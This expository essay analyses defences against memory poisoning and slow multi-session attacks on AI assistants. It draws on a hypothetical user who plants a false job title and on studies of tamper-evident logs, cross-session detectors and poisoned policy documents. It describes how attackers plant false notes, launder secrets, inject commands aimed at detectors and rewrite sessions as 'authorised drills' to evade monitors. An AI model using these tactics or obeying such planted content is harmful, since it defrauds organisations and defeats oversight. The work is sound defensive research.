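Suppose a web page has planted a false entry about an honest user. If she confirms 95% of true entries and carelessly confirms 5% of false ones, her yes multiplies the odds that the entry is true by 19. Ruth says yes whether or not the entry is true, so her answer doesn't change the odds. A yes could even count slightly against the claim, because if honest users ignore one question in ten and liars always confirm, it multiplies the odds by 0.9.

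The evidence that asking the user helps comes from tests with honest users. In the experiment by Chen, Chen and colleagues, for example, the false entries came from the assistant's own suggestions.

Sending the question to Ruth's phone would stop a colleague at her unlocked laptop from answering for her. But if Ruth herself is lying, the question has to go to someone else, such as her manager. An employer could require confirmation only for consequential changes, such as approval rights, and not for details such as a user being vegetarian.

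### Comparing with a record the speaker can't write

Kwon's staff directory, which eliminated wrong grants in the Alice experiment, is one such record. Rahman and Kim tested another, a log of the safety steps an agent has actually carried out. Their attacker plants a note claiming that a step, such as validating the source of a medical record, is already complete, and an agent that believes the note skips that step.

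Only the program that performs the steps can write to the log. Each time a step runs, the program adds an entry with a code calculated from the entry, the previous code and a secret key. Anyone who alters an entry without the key breaks the chain of codes. When the agent tries to skip a step, the defence looks for an entry with the same step and subject in an intact chain. If it finds none, the agent has to perform the step.

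Without a defence, reworded false notes succeeded in 295 of 300 trials on GPT-4o, 294 on GPT-4o-mini and 133 on Llama 3.1 8B. With the log as a defence, none succeeded on any of the three models. The defence also never stopped an agent from skipping a step that had really taken place. It ignores the wording of the note, so making a false note more persuasive does not help it succeed.

This log covers only events that the agent's own software carries out. The assistant could use it to refute a claim that it had already checked an invoice, but the log contains nothing about who leads the finance department. Each kind of claim needs its own record, and someone has to keep that record up to date. If Nadia's company updates its directory on the first of the month and promotes her on the ninth, the directory will still list her old role for about three weeks. The assistant would have to refuse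 her approvals during that time or pass them to her manager.

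## Searching many sessions for one slow attack

A consistency check compares statements about the same subject, such as Ruth's job. An attacker can avoid it by splitting an attack into parts that concern different subjects and look harmless alone. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a six-session attack of this kind on an assistant for IT staff. The user begins by asking which data sources the assistant can reach and ends by having it send an encoded summary of a configuration file to an outside address. The user gives a plausible reason for each request, such as a connection fault or a backup.

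A detector that reads each session separately can't combine evidence across them. Suppose each of the six requests is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest engineer, and the detector raises an alarm at ten to one. None of the six would trigger it. If the requests were independent evidence, the whole series would be 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to come from an attacker. But an honest engineer setting up a backup may make several of these requests for one reason, so they aren't independent. Reading sessions together can therefore expose a slow attack, but it can also raise a false alarm about an honest project.

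### Twenty-six attacks and two kinds of honest traffic

Azarafrooz's benchmark, CSTM-Bench, measures both effects. Each of its two sets has 54 scenarios, of which 26 are attacks, one of each type, and 28 are honest. Each scenario is a series of sessions with one kind of assistant, such as customer support or code review. A written policy for each assistant defines what counts as a violation.

Half of the honest scenarios are ordinary work. The other half resemble attacks without breaking the policy. In some, a user makes a long run of harmless approvals and then asks for one more. In others, several agents receive partial instructions that look coordinated only when someone reads them side by side.

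The benchmark sorts attacks by four operations, which are ways of combining sessions. One attack can use several.

| Operation | How the sessions combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulate | Each step builds on the one before | Requests for access grow a little each time |
| Compose | Parts that look unrelated form the attack together | Many harmless questions reveal a company's structure |
| Launder | Content passes through a harmless-looking step | A summary carries a secret without its label |
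| Inject on reader | Harmless parts form a command once a detector joins them | The combined text tells the detector to ignore its safety notes |

Laundering covers more here than in memory poisoning, because it includes leaking secrets as well as inserting false statements.

In the original set, every attack has at least one session that looks bad by itself. To make the second set, Azarafrooz had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the sessions a detector had flagged, with up to six attempts at each. The rewriter had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses. It got 90 of the 113 flagged sessions past the detector. In 12 of the 26 attacks, no single session then revealed the attack. One passage of the paper counts 14 such attacks, but its detection results fit 12.

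### What three detectors found

Azarafrooz tested three detectors, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The session detector judges each session alone and flags the scenario if any of them looks bad. The full-history detector reads all the sessions together, in order. The selective detector ranks messages by how surprising they are, keeps the top 50, and has the model judge only those.

| Detector | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | Ordinary honest scenarios flagged | Attack-like honest scenarios flagged |
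|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selective | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The selective detector did best on the rewritten attacks, mostly because it caught more of those in which one session still looked bad. It caught 13 of those 14, while the full-history detector caught eight. Of the 12 attacks with no visibly bad session, the selective detector caught six and the full-history detector caught five. Selecting messages mainly kept a visible clue from getting lost among honest text. It was only slightly better than reading the full history at connecting parts that were each harmless.

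The longest history filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so the full-history detector had every clue in its input, and lack of space doesn't explain the losses.

The rewriter succeeded by presenting the attacker's requests as authorised work, such as a scheduled test or an approved exercise. The detectors often accepted this although nobody had confirmed the authorisation. This is the same kind of lie as Ruth's, and a detector that relies only on what the user types can be fooled by it just as the assistant can. Some attacks in the benchmark end with a session in which the attacker tells the reviewer that everything before was an authorised drill. If a detector drops its alarm for this reason, Azarafrooz counts the attack as missed.

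Running all three detectors together would catch 21 of the 26 rewritten attacks. It would also flag at least nine of the 14 honest scenarios that resemble attacks, because the session detector alone flags nine.

Azarafrooz warns that differences between detectors are mostly smaller than the uncertainty in samples of this size. Every model that judged or rewrote sessions was a version of Claude, and nobody tuned the detectors' instructions. The rewriter also worked against the same model that later judged the sessions, so detectors built on other companies' models might do better or worse.

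### When a slow attack becomes visible

An assistant professor at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied how attacks develop over time, using 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. The sequences covered chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The assistant professor describes the study in an article republished by Stuff.

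Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions, which supports watching whole sequences. The article doesn't report at which step the effects appeared, how often a detector caught the attacks, or how many honest sequences it would have flagged. It also doesn't estimate how many sessions would need to be watched.

The risk also didn't always rise steadily. In some sequences, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. A detector that requires a steady rise would miss these attacks, and one that clears an account after a quiet week would clear some of the attackers too early.

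The article's example is a note in an employee's notebook stating that a certain person's requests already have approval. The note has no effect until that person makes a request. Similarly, the assistant's behaviour may not drift at all until Ruth's thirteenth session, because none of her earlier requests depends on her title.

### Tracing a wrong action back to an entry

If the assistant releases a payment it shouldn't have, the company can start from that action and look for its cause. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) studies how such investigations go wrong. In its main scenario, three agents with a shared memory prepare reports for a company's board. Someone uploads a document that looks like a compliance policy. In later sessions, the agents retrieve the document and follow it, putting customer numbers into the reports even though the company's real rules forbid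 this.

The researchers wrote 70 documents of this kind, 50 for finance and 20 for health care. In a simulation of 20 sessions, the agents' safety score fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and then stayed there, so a monitor switched on in session six would have recorded stable behaviour.

Ahad and colleagues ran an existing tool for diagnosing agent failures on 64 cases with confirmed harm, and it identified the model as the cause in all of them. A company that believed this result would retrain the model and leave the false policy in memory, where it would cause the same violation again.

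They also prove that session logs can't establish whether an agent's memory was poisoned, because a badly behaved model with a clean memory could have produced the same log. In practice, agents cited the planted document as their authority in 59 of 65 valid cases, so an investigator who read their reasoning would at least know which document to check.

A counterfactual test goes further than reading logs by removing an entry from memory, running the task again and checking whether the wrong action disappears. Ahad and colleagues built a version that identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases and raised no false alarms. A tool that examined only the content of entries identified none. The reported statistics fit 21 correct answers out of 24. If that was the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%.

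The test takes a lot of computation. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of how retrieved memories change an agent's behaviour, leaving out one memory at a time requires one replay per retrieved memory. Testing one suspicious payment with 15 retrieved memories therefore takes 15 replays.

Removing one entry at a time can also fail when a claim is repeated. If Ruth's claim fills 12 of the 15 places, removing any one copy leaves 11, and the assistant probably still approves the invoice, so the test would find no responsible entry. An investigator could instead remove every entry about Ruth's authority at once. This takes only one extra replay, but the software must recognise that all 12 entries concern her authority.

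Even a successful test shows only that the approval depended on those entries. The real finance lead's approvals also depend on a stored job title, and a replay without that title would fail in the same way.

Ahad and colleagues had more success with a monitor that looks for entries with unusually wide influence on retrieval. In their test, it separated the planted documents from honest ones perfectly. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid it, because a false policy that agents seldom retrieve does little damage. But Ruth's claim only has to be retrieved once to do damage, when she asks for the payment.

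### Why most alarms would be false

Unlike real traffic, these tests contain about as many attacks as honest cases, or more. In actual use, almost every account a detector checks probably belongs to someone honest.

Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of honest accounts. The chance that an alert is right is

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0089,

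or 0.89%. Among a million accounts, 100 are under attack and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 honest accounts, about 111 for each attack it finds. The table shows how this changes with the quality of the detector.

| Attacks caught | Honest accounts flagged | True alerts per million accounts | False alerts per million accounts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
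| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching every attack would barely help, because the results depend far more on the false-alarm rate. Small benchmarks can't measure that rate precisely enough. The selective detector flagged none of 14 ordinary honest scenarios, but this shows only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 19%, with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 honest histories with no false alarms.

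A company that blocked accounts on such alerts would lock out 111 honest people for every attacker it stopped, so human review is more realistic. At ten minutes each, the example's 10,089 alerts would take about 1,680 hours to review, or most of a year's work for one person. Reviewers may stop looking carefully when they find nothing wrong in 111 of every 112 cases. Even a careful reviewer may not recognise a plain lie without a record to compare it with.

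The false alarms would also fall unevenly. The same honest users would probably be flagged, and have to explain themselves, again and again, because the detector reacts to unusual histories. A consultant may have a different role at each client, a carer may write on behalf of two relatives, and a temporary manager may gain and lose approval rights several times a year. If each monthly check instead flagged a random 1% of honest users, about 11% would be flagged at least once in a year.

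An operator can reduce false alarms by searching a user's history only when the user requests something risky, such as approving a payment. Suppose 1 user in 100 ever makes such a request, and all the attackers are among them. The detector then reads 10,000 histories instead of a million. It still catches 90 attacks but raises only 99 false alarms, so almost half of its alerts are right. This assumes that its false alarm rate is no higher for people who handle payments than for anyone else, which is optimistic, since their honest sessions contain more of what it looks for. After an alert, the operator could require a second person to approve the payment and leave the rest of the account alone.

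### What the detector can read, and who pays for it

Even a large context window holds a limited history. The LongMemEval histories contain about 115,000 tokens for 50 sessions, so a window of one million tokens would hold about 435 sessions of that length. Someone who opens five sessions every working day would fill it in about four months. The software would then have to leave out some sessions, most naturally the oldest, and these might include the only one in which Ruth called herself a junior buyer.

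Keeping 50 selected messages avoids this limit but makes earlier computation harder to reuse, because a model can reuse it only up to the first point where its input changes. In Azarafrooz's test, on average only the first 44% of the selection stayed the same from one check to the next, so the model would have had to process the rest again.

Users can also delete sessions. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, so Ruth could delete the conversations in which she planted her claim while the claim stayed in memory. A provider could keep deleted chats for security checks, but people who delete a chat about an illness or a divorce expect it to be gone.

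CSTM-Bench gives each detector all the sessions of a scenario together, but a real detector has access to only one account at a time unless the operator links them, so it could miss an attack spread across several accounts. Even with all the sessions together, a detector can fail. After rewriting, the selective detector missed an attack type that moves between identities, because the messages in which the identity changed no longer ranked among the 50 most surprising, while the full-history detector caught it.

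Searching across sessions reduces users' privacy. Any honest-looking session could be part of an attack, so the search can't ignore a conversation just because it contains no hidden command, as a command filter can. An employer who searched a year of staff conversations for someone like Ruth would also collect questions about illnesses, debts and other jobs. The selective detector stores less, but it keeps the most surprising messages, which may well be the most personal.

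Some designs need less access. The detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) monitors only which tools an assistant uses, in what order and when. It can detect that the assistant read its memory before sending an email, without access to the contents of either. This works only if reading memory is a visible step, as in OpenClaw but not in HERMES. The paper's subtitle calls the detector "falsified" as a standalone tool. The pattern would also be too common to help with payments, because an assistant may read its memory even before approving a legitimate one.

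*SuperLocalMemory* protects privacy differently, by keeping all memories on the user's own device. An outside attacker then can't write to the memory over the network, but no one except the user can search it. If Ruth owns the device, she controls the evidence against herself.

### How closely these attacks resemble a false profile

Most of the attacks in CSTM-Bench end in a request that the assistant's policy forbids, such as sending out credentials. A detector can recognise that request if it connects enough of what came before. Ruth's final request is one the policy allows from a finance lead, and nothing in the policy shows whether she is one. Ahad and colleagues' planted documents are more like Ruth's case, because they are false statements that an assistant accepts as authoritative. But they come from an upload and concern a company rule, not the person typing.

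Judging by name, the benchmark attack closest to Ruth's is the "role escalation ladder", in which a user gains privileges over 5 to 20 sessions. All three detectors caught it in both sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they would catch Ruth, because the requests change in an escalation, while her story stays the same. Her sessions look more like the honest scenario in which a long run of harmless approvals is followed by one more. A detector tuned to flag her might also flag that scenario and lose points, and it would annoy the real finance lead, who approves invoices every week.

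A search of her whole history might still find indirect evidence. A finance lead would seldom ask how to raise a purchase order or whom to see about a budget code, and Ruth may have asked both. If such questions are ten times as likely from someone lying about the job as from someone who has it, they would raise the chance that she is lying from the starting rate of 1 account in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That is far too low to justify refusing her request but enough to justify looking her up in the staff directory, which the assistant could have done without reading any of her old sessions.
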